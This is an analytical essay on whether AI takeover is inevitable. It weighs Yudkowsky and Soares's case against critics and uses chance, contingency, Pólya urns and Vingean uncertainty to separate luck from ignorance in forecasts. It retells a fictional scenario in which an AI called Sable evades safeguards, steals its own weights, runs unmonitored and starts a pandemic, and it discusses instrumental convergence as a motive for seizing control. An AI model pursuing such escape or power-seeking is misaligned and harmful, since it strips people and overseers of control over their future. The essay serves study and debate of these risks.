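# Chance and Contingency in AI Takeover, and Whether Its Outcome Can Be Treated as Settled

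## AI takeover and the claim that it is inevitable

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. It can happen suddenly or gradually, and it need not kill anyone, but it does cause disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future. In *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, the campaign group PauseAI says that nearly everyone would lose control of the future in a takeover, and it treats whether they would also die as a separate question, though it thinks this likely.

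Most writers on the subject have in mind a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. They worry that it would be misaligned, with goals that conflict with what its makers, or people in general, want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied this risk for two decades, explains in *The Problem* that goal-oriented behaviour means only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term result. This requires neither feelings nor malice. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win.

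### Sudden and gradual takeover

The best-known recent picture of a sudden takeover is a fictional scenario that takes up three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, retells the plot. An AI named Sable gets around its safeguards and steals its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. It runs a copy of itself that nobody monitors, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after this, then invents microscopic self-copying factories and covers the Earth with power plants. This order of events matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone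 Dies”* (2025), they think that even an AI on the level of a moderately gifted human genius would outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself at will and work without rest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how ordinary incentives could gradually weaken human influence over the economy and other large systems, without an AI like Sable, a single leap in AI ability, or any openly hostile machine. In one version, set out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to live, though each employer may have had a sensible reason to automate.

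The Sable story requires an AI to gain a large advantage in ability quickly, before anyone can respond. The gradual version can work with weaker machines, but only if companies and governments keep deploying them for years while problems visibly accumulate, which needs explaining. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts, points out that they also assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress will be uninterrupted. A long interruption, say from a treaty or an economic crash, would therefore disrupt the gradual story too.

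### Three questions inside one forecast

Anyone who forecasts an AI takeover has to judge whether people will build AI capable of it, whether that AI will be misaligned and try to take control, and whether it will succeed. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini make a similar division in their *Philosophy Compass* survey, which separately reviews the reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power, that they might obtain it, and that people might build and deploy such systems anyway. People can call any of these three steps inevitable, so two people who argue over whether takeover is inevitable may be arguing about different things.

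Some people claim that the development of superintelligence is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it "will predictably be developed at some point", and Kraus lists their grounds: company executives openly plan to build it and stand to profit, AI could automate AI research and speed up the work, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. These grounds show that superintelligence is probably possible and that powerful people want it, but not that nobody could stop them. The essay *On Inevitability* makes this objection, noting that only the United States and China are in the race and that the work is concentrated in a few companies with little political power to resist regulation. It was easier to argue that the spread of nuclear weapons was unstoppable when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them than it is to argue the same about superintelligence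 now. Yudkowsky and Soares do not really disagree about the near term. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on their book's companion website, they write that stopping is not impossible and "might not even be all that hard".

Others say that a takeover attempt is inevitable. PauseAI holds that once a capable superintelligence exists, it is "not a question of if a takeover attempt will happen, but when". It argues that somebody might instruct an AI to seize control, and that even without such an instruction, control is useful for almost any other aim. For example, an AI that someone has set to calculate pi has a use for every computer in the world. This tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, is called instrumental convergence. The argument requires only one superintelligence to make the attempt.

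The argument depends mostly on that last step, which works only if the dangerous situation lasts. PauseAI itself allows that a superintelligence that shared human aims might be able to prevent others from taking over. The likelihood of misalignment is also disputed. MIRI expects training to produce unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar when good nutrition was what helped them survive. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, run tests and make changes.

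As for whether a takeover would succeed, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a human defence against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. People could strengthen every obstacle that Sable gets past in the story. AI companies could guard their weights better, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheap, fast models could scan a suspect system's messages and memory for signs of a plot. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and it is an open question whose side they would be on.

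Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of superintelligence. MIRI defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". If superintelligence is militarily superior by definition, then the success of a takeover is more or less assumed, and what remains to be argued is whether anyone will build such an AI. Under a definition based on mental tasks, like the one above, one must still argue that a takeover would succeed.

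The three questions best suit a sudden takeover. A gradual takeover may never involve an attempt to seize control, since people themselves hand over the work and the decisions. The relevant questions are then whether the combined result goes against what people want and whether they could still reverse it.

### What the "if" in the title does

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This outcome goes further than takeover, but it is conditional on both whether someone builds a superintelligence and how they build it. The claim does not cover a superintelligence built much later with methods people understood far better, so the authors can expect superintelligence to arrive "at some point" without predicting that everyone will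 die.

An unconditional forecast has to put a number on the building as well. If only a superintelligence could take over, then:

probability of takeover = probability that someone builds it × probability of takeover if someone does

Suppose, just for illustration, that a person puts the second factor at 95%. If she thinks it 80% likely that someone builds a superintelligence this century, her overall figure is 76%. Now suppose governments sign a treaty that she trusts, and she lowers the chance of building to 20%. Her overall figure drops to 19%, although she has not changed her mind at all about what a superintelligence would do. (If Kulveit and colleagues are right that weaker systems could also disempower humanity by degrees, the sum needs another term, and the treaty would buy her somewhat less.)

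An alignment researcher at MIRI relies on this distinction in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a philosophy blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that the title claim is, in the book's terms, an easy call, but that whether humanity will build superintelligence soon is not. He summarizes MIRI's outlook as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

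The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks it about 90% likely that people will eventually build such AI, but he puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at only 2.6%. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 2.9% if such AI is built. He therefore has very little hope that humanity will hold back, but a great deal of hope about what happens if it doesn't. MIRI, by contrast, places its hope in humanity holding back and has very little hope about the outcome otherwise.

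MIRI's statements about extinction do not all depend on the same condition. *The Problem* calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with present methods. It also reports that MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive near-term policy response. The second condition is political, and that estimate already includes the chance that someone builds superintelligence.

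### Where the main writers stand

In 2022, Soares gave one of the plainest high estimates, putting the probability of ruin from advanced AI within the lifetimes of people now living at more than 90%, because he thought many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. His estimate covered only misalignment, not deliberate misuse. It was unconditional, so it already allowed for the possibility that humanity finds some way around the problem.

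Holden Karnofsky, another longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that humanity might avoid takeover even if it prepares very little. He called this "success without dignity", a play on "death with dignity", which Yudkowsky had announced as MIRI's strategy the year before. Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding takeover at better than 10% even in a world where the field working on AI misalignment barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

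Karnofsky started with AI of roughly human ability and thought that aligning it might turn out to be easy or extremely hard. If it is easy, or if fairly ordinary measures suffice (such as training some AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, or searching hard for inputs that make a model misbehave), well-behaved systems could come to heavily outnumber the others. People could then use them to do alignment research, patch security holes, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough that governments act. Karnofsky granted that all this was vague and perhaps wishful. But he thought the burden of proof lay on the other side, because takeover is a fairly specific event and his assumptions did not constrain the future very much. The MIRI writers reject that starting point because they think most of the possible outcomes are bad.

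When he wrote, companies trained their most capable models mainly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. He counted this as part of the luck he hoped for, but guessed that it would not last. *On Inevitability* notes that the industry's focus has since moved to reinforcement learning. This doesn't refute him, because his case never rested on a single stroke of luck, but it makes the easy version of his story less likely than it looked.

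The two stated figures could be only a few percentage points apart. A more than 90% chance of ruin leaves a less than 10% chance of survival, and Karnofsky claimed only that survival was more than 10% likely in a world that hardly prepares. The disagreement is clearer over the main arguments for hopelessness, each of which he thought less than 50% likely to hold.

Sceptics call near-certainty about AI takeover unwarranted. Kraus thinks it was premature of Yudkowsky to tell a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system could win, or how the world will change beforehand. Kraus thinks it just as premature for the doubters to declare victory. Some experts go further and find loss of control implausible, though expert opinion varies greatly, according to ASIS International's account of the 2026 International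 AI Safety Report. The report defines loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, which is less than a takeover.

None of these figures, not even 99.5%, amounts to determinism, the view that the present state of the world already fixes the result. A 99.5% chance of dying leaves a one in 200 chance of surviving, and a person can believe that survival might literally happen. Hardly anyone writing about AI claims more than a high probability. The closest is Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that survival was "unattainable", made in a post dated April 1 and ostensibly presented as a joke. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from April 2023, states the usual position. It calls the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless", and its author adds that he would not be working on the problem if he were totally confident of a bad end. He and his colleagues mostly believe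 that a great many different paths lead to the same outcome.

That claim is testable, and it still leaves room for luck. Could luck still change whether anyone builds such a system, what goals it ends up with, or whether it achieves them?

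## What it means for an outcome to depend on chance

Someone tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with her hand before anybody sees it. A bystander should give heads a credence of 50%, since nothing he knows favours either side. The chance of heads, however, is its probability given everything that is true of the world up to now. Because the coin has landed, that chance is either 0 or 100%, whatever it was while the coin was in the air. The bystander is uncertain only because he cannot see the coin.

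A forecaster could put the probability of AI takeover at 50% for different reasons. She may think the future is open, so that if the world could run forward twice from this morning, takeover might happen one time and not the other. Or she may think the outcome is already all but settled, for instance by how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and that she just doesn't know which outcome it will be.

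### Chance, ignorance, chaos and path dependence

If an outcome depends on chance, a forecaster who knew every fact about the present would still be unsure of it. If she is merely ignorant, there is a fact that would settle the question, but she doesn't know it. She can reduce her ignorance by investigating, for example by lifting the hand that covers a tossed coin, but no investigation removes chance.

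A system can be chaotic without involving any chance, though people often take chaos for a kind of chance. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow, so small gaps in our knowledge of the present eventually make long-range prediction fail. If a difference doubles every day, one part in a billion becomes as large as the whole in about thirty days, even if each day follows strictly from the day before. In a blog post titled *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty paraphrases the meteorologist Edward Lorenz as saying that the present determines the future, but the approximate present does not approximately determine it.

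A process is path dependent when early events, or their order, have a lasting effect on where it ends. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because typists learn the layout they find on their machines and manufacturers build the layout that typists know. Path dependence can look like chaos in hindsight, since a small early event makes a large difference in both, but a chaotic system such as the weather never settles down, whereas a path-dependent process may settle very firmly. The early events can be deliberate choices as well as accidents.

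### Contingency in history and biology

Writers on history often use *contingency* to mean an outcome's dependence on events that could easily have gone differently, but they do not use the word consistently. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects passages that variously link it to chance, unpredictability and free will.

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in 1989 imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result. In the journal article *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), Beatty separates two claims that Gould treated as one.

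In one sense, an outcome depends on chance if the same starting point can lead unpredictably to different outcomes. Gould's example was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate (the group that includes all vertebrates), which survived when many other animals of the Cambrian period died out. If the survivors were no better adapted than the animals that died out, survival was something like a lottery, and in some reruns of evolution *Pikaia* would die out and humans would never appear.

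The other claim is that outcomes depend on particular earlier states. Whales and fish both lack legs, for example, but whales have the remains of a pelvis because their ancestors walked on four legs. Beatty gives a marble at the bottom of a bowl as a case without this dependence, since it could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip and its position doesn't show where it started. Beatty suggests that the two claims can also be combined into one definition, in which a sequence of events is contingent if the earlier states were necessary, or nearly necessary, for the outcome but did not guarantee it.

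Someone could accept either claim about AI takeover and reject the other. She might think that the outcome depends entirely on which training methods companies adopt, but is certain once they have adopted them. Or she might think that the methods make little difference and that the outcome is a matter of chance.

Biologists have looked for evidence on both claims, with mixed results. Beatty describes a study by Jonathan Losos and colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on four Caribbean islands. No species lives on more than one of the islands, yet the same body types appear on all four, such as a short-legged lizard that creeps along twigs and a longer-legged one that runs on trunks and the ground. The lizards seem to have reached similar outcomes from different starting points, much as marbles settle at the bottom of a bowl wherever they are released.

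As Beatty describes it, Richard Lenski's group started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in identical conditions, with a supply of citrate that the bacteria could not use as food. After 30,000 generations, none of the populations had evolved the ability to use it. By generation 31,500, one had. The researchers had been freezing samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and run its evolution again. When they did, the ability to use citrate evolved repeatedly. The twelve populations had diverged by chance, but by then this one had changed in ways that made the result repeatable. Whether the result depended on chance therefore changed over time, and the same could be true of AI takeover.

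The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treats contingency as a matter of degree. In *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) and earlier work, she ties it to sensitivity to initial conditions. An outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more a small change at the start would have altered it. Beatty thinks this account is incomplete, because rerunning history from an altered starting point shows how much the alteration mattered but not whether it could have come about by luck. To learn that, one has to rerun history from exactly the same point.

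Ben-Menahem's version has the advantage of working whether or not the world is deterministic. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) builds on this and argues that the dispute over contingency and inevitability is almost completely independent of the one over determinism. On this view, an outcome is contingent if the histories consistent with our descriptions of the past diverge, and inevitable if they converge. Bouterse's example is the 1914 attempt on Archduke Franz Ferdinand's life. In a deterministic world, the exact state of things that morning fixed his death. But a historian's description of that morning fits many slightly different worlds, and in some of them he lives. If the First World War doesn't happen in those worlds, it was contingent, even though it was also determined. If it happens in them anyway, it was inevitable in a stronger sense than being determined.

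Most people who call AI takeover inevitable mean it in this stronger sense, which neither requires determinism nor gains any support from it.

A contingent outcome can also be easy to predict. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, take this idea from the philosopher Eric Desjardins, who describes contingency in terms of probabilities. Suppose that an outcome requires two events in turn, each with a probability of 0.5. The outcome has a probability of 0.25, but if something lowers the first event's probability to 0.2, the outcome's probability falls to 0.1. The outcome is contingent because its probability changes with what happened earlier, and under this definition a contingent outcome can still have a high probability. A person can therefore put the probability of takeover at 95% and still believe that it depends on a single decision, if she expects that decision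 to go badly.

### Early luck in Pólya's urn

The standard mathematical model of luck that becomes permanent is an urn, which George Pólya used to describe the spread of infectious disease. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the original version, in which the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it to the urn with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever.

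Suppose the first draw is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and if red comes up again it rises to 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice that of three heads in a row with a fair coin. The first draw moved the share of red balls by 17 percentage points. After a thousand draws the urn holds 1,002 balls, and the next draw can move the share by less than a tenth of a point, so the share settles down. It settles at a random value, and because the urn started with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

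The early draws strongly affect the outcome. At the start, red has a 50% chance of ending up as the majority colour. One red draw raises this to 75%, and eight reds in the first ten draws raise it to about 97%. Someone who first saw the urn when it was 80% red might look for some advantage that red had, although its lead came from chance.

Slightly different rules give very different results. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes urns in which a colour's chance of being drawn is not proportional to the number of balls of that colour. If the chance is proportional to the square of that number, then from some point on only one colour is drawn. If it is proportional to the square root, the colours' shares even out.

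Pemantle also describes an urn, due to Bernard Friedman, in which each draw adds some balls of the other colour as well. The share of red always returns to one half eventually, even if a draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. But with those numbers, the total number of draws has to grow by a factor of more than 10<sup>150</sup> to halve an early lead, so the early luck is permanent for any practical purpose. A person who argues that early accidents in AI development will stop mattering has to show that something counteracts them, and that it is strong enough to work before anything irreversible happens.

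Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* argues that path dependence in technology is probably quite strong but has limits. Clancy thinks that if history ran again, the timing, order and details of inventions could differ a lot, but the major technologies would tend to appear sooner or later. This gives some support to the idea that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, but much less to the idea that they will build it soon or with present methods. MIRI's conditional claim about extinction is specifically about present methods.

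Another property of the urn makes it hard to learn about luck from a single history. Suppose a bent coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The probability of three heads in a row is again 1/4. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) explains that every sequence of draws from Pólya's urn has exactly the same probability as the matching sequence of tosses. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), statisticians therefore use the urn to represent how a learner's information changes, rather than anything happening in the world.

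So someone who sees only the list of colours cannot tell whether red got ahead through early luck or because the process favoured it from the beginning. To find out, she would have to rerun the process from the start several times.

### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with pop music. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

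They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in every world and about 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads, which strengthened the influence of earlier visitors.

The researchers used the independent group's choices to measure each song's quality, or at least its appeal to this audience. On average, better songs did better. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so ordinary variation in taste between groups of that size does not explain the difference. The worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and the same kind of people, and Salganik and colleagues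 conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this unpredictability.

Outcomes varied more in the second run, where social influence was stronger. That comparison is a little less secure because the mix of participants also changed. Salganik and colleagues report that 36% were female in the first run and 74% in the second, though they doubt this had a substantial effect. A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the mechanism more directly by showing people false download counts that inverted the real ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the effect had limits.

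In both runs, all eight worlds had bigger hits and bigger flops than the independent group did. One could have predicted that there would be runaway hits, but not which songs they would be. Whether an outcome is contingent therefore depends on how one describes it. Similarly, which company builds the first superintelligence may be a matter of luck, even if it is not a matter of luck that some company does.

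An experiment on teenagers' taste in music gives a reason to distrust hindsight, though it can't show how much luck there is in AI development. The more the participants could see of one another's choices, the more they agreed, so anyone living in just one of the experiment's worlds would have found its hits fairly easy to explain. Nobody can run the history of AI eight times. The nearest substitute is to look for accidents that separate otherwise similar histories, such as assassination attempts that narrowly succeed or fail.

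### How much of a forecast is luck

The distinction between chance and ignorance can be put into numbers. Take every world that might, for all a forecaster knows, be the actual one, and let p be the chance of takeover in that world. Her overall credence, p̄, is the average of these chances, weighted by how likely she thinks each world is. The law of total variance then splits her uncertainty into two parts:

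p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The left side measures her total uncertainty about whether takeover will happen. It is largest, at 0.25, when p̄ is 50%, and it is zero when she is certain. E is the average over all the worlds, so E[p(1 − p)], the chance part, is the uncertainty she would still have, on average, if she found out which world she lived in. Var(p), the ignorance part, measures how much the chances differ from one world to another. The chance part equals p̄ − E[p²] and the ignorance part equals E[p²] − p̄², so together they equal p̄ − p̄², which is the left side.

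Machine learning researchers use the same formula to judge how far to trust a model's predictions. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) derives it for that purpose, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) applies it. The latter paper calls the chance part aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) and the ignorance part epistemic uncertainty.

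Here are three forecasters who all say 50%:

| What the forecaster believes | Chance part | Ignorance part | Share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.5 in every world | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| p could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.167 | 0.083 | 67% |
| p is 0.01 in half the worlds and 0.99 in the other half | 0.0099 | 0.2401 | 4% |

The forecaster in the top row thinks that the future is wide open. The one in the bottom row thinks that it is very nearly settled and that she doesn't know how. (The exact percentages depend on the measure. If she used entropy, the other common measure of uncertainty, chance would make up 8% of the bottom row instead of 4%.)

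So nobody can use a stated probability of takeover to work out how much luck matters, even if the probability is high or low. A credence of 95% could mean that takeover has a 95% chance in every world, so humanity would have a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding it. It could also mean that takeover is certain in 95% of the worlds and impossible in the rest, in which case the outcome doesn't depend on luck.

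Holden Karnofsky's view, for example, seems to involve a good deal of ignorance in this sense, since much of his hope rested on alignment turning out to be easy. How hard it is to align a given kind of system is largely a fixed but undiscovered fact, like the face of the covered coin. When he wrote that humanity might survive by luck, he partly meant that this fact may already be in our favor.

Which row of the table applies affects what the forecaster should do. In the bottom row, research showing which kind of world we live in would move her estimate from 50% to either 1% or 99%. In the top row, the same research would leave her estimate at 50%, because the probability is the same in every world, and she would do better to prepare for either outcome.

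People's decisions can still matter when chance has only a small share in the outcome, because each p already accounts for what people in that world are likely to do. If takeover has a 99% chance in some world largely because its governments will almost certainly fail to act, a government that did act could still change the result.

### Whether microscopic randomness changes anything

The size of the chance part also depends on how fully one describes each world. If physics is deterministic and a description includes the position and motion of every particle, then p is either 0 or 1 in every world and the chance part is zero, even for a coin that is still in the air. Defined this strictly, chance would be of little use to a forecaster. She can instead describe the worlds more coarsely, by such things as how hard alignment is and which companies are ahead, and leave out the movements of individual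 air molecules. The coin then has a 50% chance of heads. Ereshefsky and Turner similarly note that a toss can be fair, with each side coming up half the time, even if countless microscopic influences determine every result.

On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, physics is not deterministic, because earlier events do not fix things like the exact moment when a radioactive atom decays. Even a complete description of the world would then leave some outcomes open. How much this randomness affects something as large as an AI takeover would depend on whether anything magnifies these tiny events. Random jostling by atoms does not stop a marble from reaching the bottom of a bowl, but in a chaotic system it can eventually change the outcome completely. If many paths lead to takeover, quantum randomness might change the path without changing the outcome. If takeover depends on some accident of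 timing, it would depend on it just as much in a deterministic world, where the accident would come from details too small for anyone to measure.

The forecaster's number should be the same in both cases, because she can't see those details whether or not something fixed them in advance. Philosophers disagree about whether determinism matters for understanding the past. Beatty and his co-authors hold that history "only really matters in an indeterministic world". Beatty argues that a determinist who says things could have gone otherwise has to imagine a small miracle that changes the starting point, while someone who believes in real chance does not. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that people need historical explanations because they lack information, and that they would lack it under any physics. Their answer seems to be enough for a forecast, since a forecaster lacks information too.

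Determinism would not make precautions pointless, either. Even if a householder was always going to install a smoke alarm, the alarm still wakes her when the house catches fire. A treaty that was bound to come about could likewise prevent a takeover.

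## Predicting the end without predicting the path

People can sometimes predict how something will end without knowing how it will get there. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on this idea, and the introduction to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*. Adler, in his review of the book, describes a hard call as a prediction that small variations in the world could overturn. The date of the first superintelligence, the technology behind it, and the steps it would take against humanity are all hard calls. An easy call is a prediction of the state a system settles into whichever path it takes. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an endpoint is predictable when almost all pathways lead to it. They think humanity's fate is predictable in this way if anyone builds a superintelligence with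 present methods.

This would make takeover inevitable in Bouterse's sense, since histories that differ in almost everything else would end the same way. It would not make takeover certain. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the phrase "easy call" and found one such prediction that failed. In 1972, anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her in their last chapter as a reason for hope.

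### Ice cubes and coin tosses

The introduction, as Quirk quotes it, gives two examples. Nobody knows which numbers will come up in a lottery, but we can safely predict that a particular ticket won't win. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after the cube drops into hot water, but the ice will almost certainly melt.

A result can be nearly certain even when the steps leading to it are unpredictable. If a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times, any particular sequence of heads and tails has a chance of about one in 10<sup>3010</sup>. But the chance that between 48% and 52% of the tosses come up heads is about 99.99%, because almost all the possible sequences fall in that range.

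This works because the tosses don't influence one another. In Pólya's urn, each draw changes the odds of the next, and the final share of red could be anything. Many small uncertainties therefore don't always add up to a confident prediction. We can predict that the ice in the glass will melt because the molecules' random movements mostly cancel out while heat keeps flowing into the ice. Someone who compares AI to melting ice has to say what corresponds to the heat.

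Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the kind of confidence people have in natural laws. Yudkowsky and Soares's other main comparison, with chess, is closer to their argument because it involves a machine pursuing a result.

### Expecting Stockfish to win

A person playing chess against Stockfish can't predict its moves, because to do that she would have to play at least as well as it does, but she can easily predict that she will lose. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same holds for AIs acting in the real world. The smarter they are, the harder it is to predict what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will get what they are aiming for.

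Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*, with Garry Kasparov as the chess player. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the drive started in another part of town. His confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

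Some readers asked how this differs from ordinary statistics. One of them, in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun*, pointed out that a long run of coin tosses also has a predictable result, though nobody thinks a coin is intelligent. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* explained the difference using a pinball machine. Anyone who knows the odds of every bounce can prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win.

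Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, explains why. Suppose a novice plays against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and it has 20 legal moves on some turn. She can't tell which is best, so she gives each a probability of 5%. She then plays a second program, RandomBlue, which chooses its moves at random using her probabilities. She has the same expectations about the next move in both games, but very different ones about who will win. She should also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than she realized, and her position is worse than she believed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered.

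Vingean uncertainty is the state of being less sure what an intelligent agent will do but more sure of the outcome. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer. When he tried to write about a mind greater than any human's, an editor told him that no one could write that story. Vingean uncertainty is possible in chess because the rules fix the consequences of every move, but no player can work them all out. A novice's confidence about the result comes from what she knows about her opponent.

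People know how good Stockfish is because it has played many games, but there is no such record for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares point instead to what has usually happened when groups with very different technology met, as when the Aztecs faced guns. Arbital also describes an exception. Greater intelligence brings no advantage in a very simple, closed game if people already know the best possible play. For example, no machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses.

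### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning needs four premises about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence with present methods:

1. The AI would steer persistently towards some end.
2. That end would conflict with human control of the future.
3. The AI's advantage over humanity would be decisive.
4. Many different routes would get it there, so blocking a few of them would not help.

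If all four premises are true, takeover follows no matter which company builds the AI or what the AI tries first. Adler divides the book's argument in much the same way, but his second premise is stronger because the book's conclusion is human extinction. His premise is that the AI would achieve its goals best without thriving humans.

The second premise raises a difficulty that the drive to the airport does not. Yudkowsky could predict where the drive would end because he knew what his friend wanted, and he writes in the same essay that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because he understands Kasparov's goals. But according to a passage from the book quoted in *Book Review*, a long and mostly sympathetic review, a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict". So the forecast can't depend on knowing what the AI wants.

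Yudkowsky and Soares address this by combining the chess game with something like the lottery. They think hardly any of the preferences an AI might end up with would match what people want, so a match is about as likely as a winning ticket. Most of the other preferences would give the AI a reason to take control, because of instrumental convergence. Arbital illustrates how someone can recognize means without knowing the ends they serve. A person who found a well-made alien machine could see that its superconducting cables were there to carry power efficiently, even if she didn't know what the power was for.

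Every ticket in a lottery has the same chance of winning, but training does not pick goals evenly from a list. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, using the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Without specific evidence, nobody should suspect the colleague of trying to poison everybody, even though one could say that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous and that poisoning is one of them. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. Their objection leaves open which goals training favours, but it shows that counting the possible goals can't settle the matter.

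### An unlikely story with a likely ending

Critics can find plenty to attack in the story of Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *One Extinction Scenario* that the story isn't a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible by itself, but the probability of the whole path falls with every choice. If a story depends on ten details, each 70% likely given the ones before, its probability is less than 3%.

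Yudkowsky and Soares picked the plot of the Sable story because it was plausible and easy to write, and they expect the real future to be much stranger. Most people in 1925 had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. Anyone describing social media and obesity to them would first have had to change their listeners' whole view of the world, and an accurate account might have sounded less believable than an invented one. Yudkowsky and Soares even slowed Sable down to keep the story plausible. They explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that real history often advances in sudden bursts, as when people woke up in August 1945 to news of the atomic bomb.

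An improbable path does not make the ending improbable, because the probability of the ending is a sum over all the paths:

P(takeover) = Σ P(path) × P(takeover given that path)

Suppose that 1,000 equally likely paths could follow once a superintelligence is built, and that 950 of them end in takeover. Each path has a probability of only 0.1%, but takeover has a probability of 95%. If a critic proves that one of the 950 is impossible, 949 of the remaining 999 still end in takeover, and the probability of takeover falls to 94.995%.

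The critic does much better if she finds a weakness that the paths share. If every path to takeover required the AI to copy its weights out of the company's computers, and it had only a 60% chance of managing this, takeover could be at most 60% likely, however many paths there were. The pandemic in Sable's story is only one method of attack, but many stories may depend on the theft of the weights, so an objection to the theft could rule out all of those at once.

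On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways their story could have started. In one, a breakthrough in learning or memory makes AIs much more capable. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In the third, AI spreads gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, while people patch its faults, until one ordinary day the AIs could cut humanity out if they worked together.

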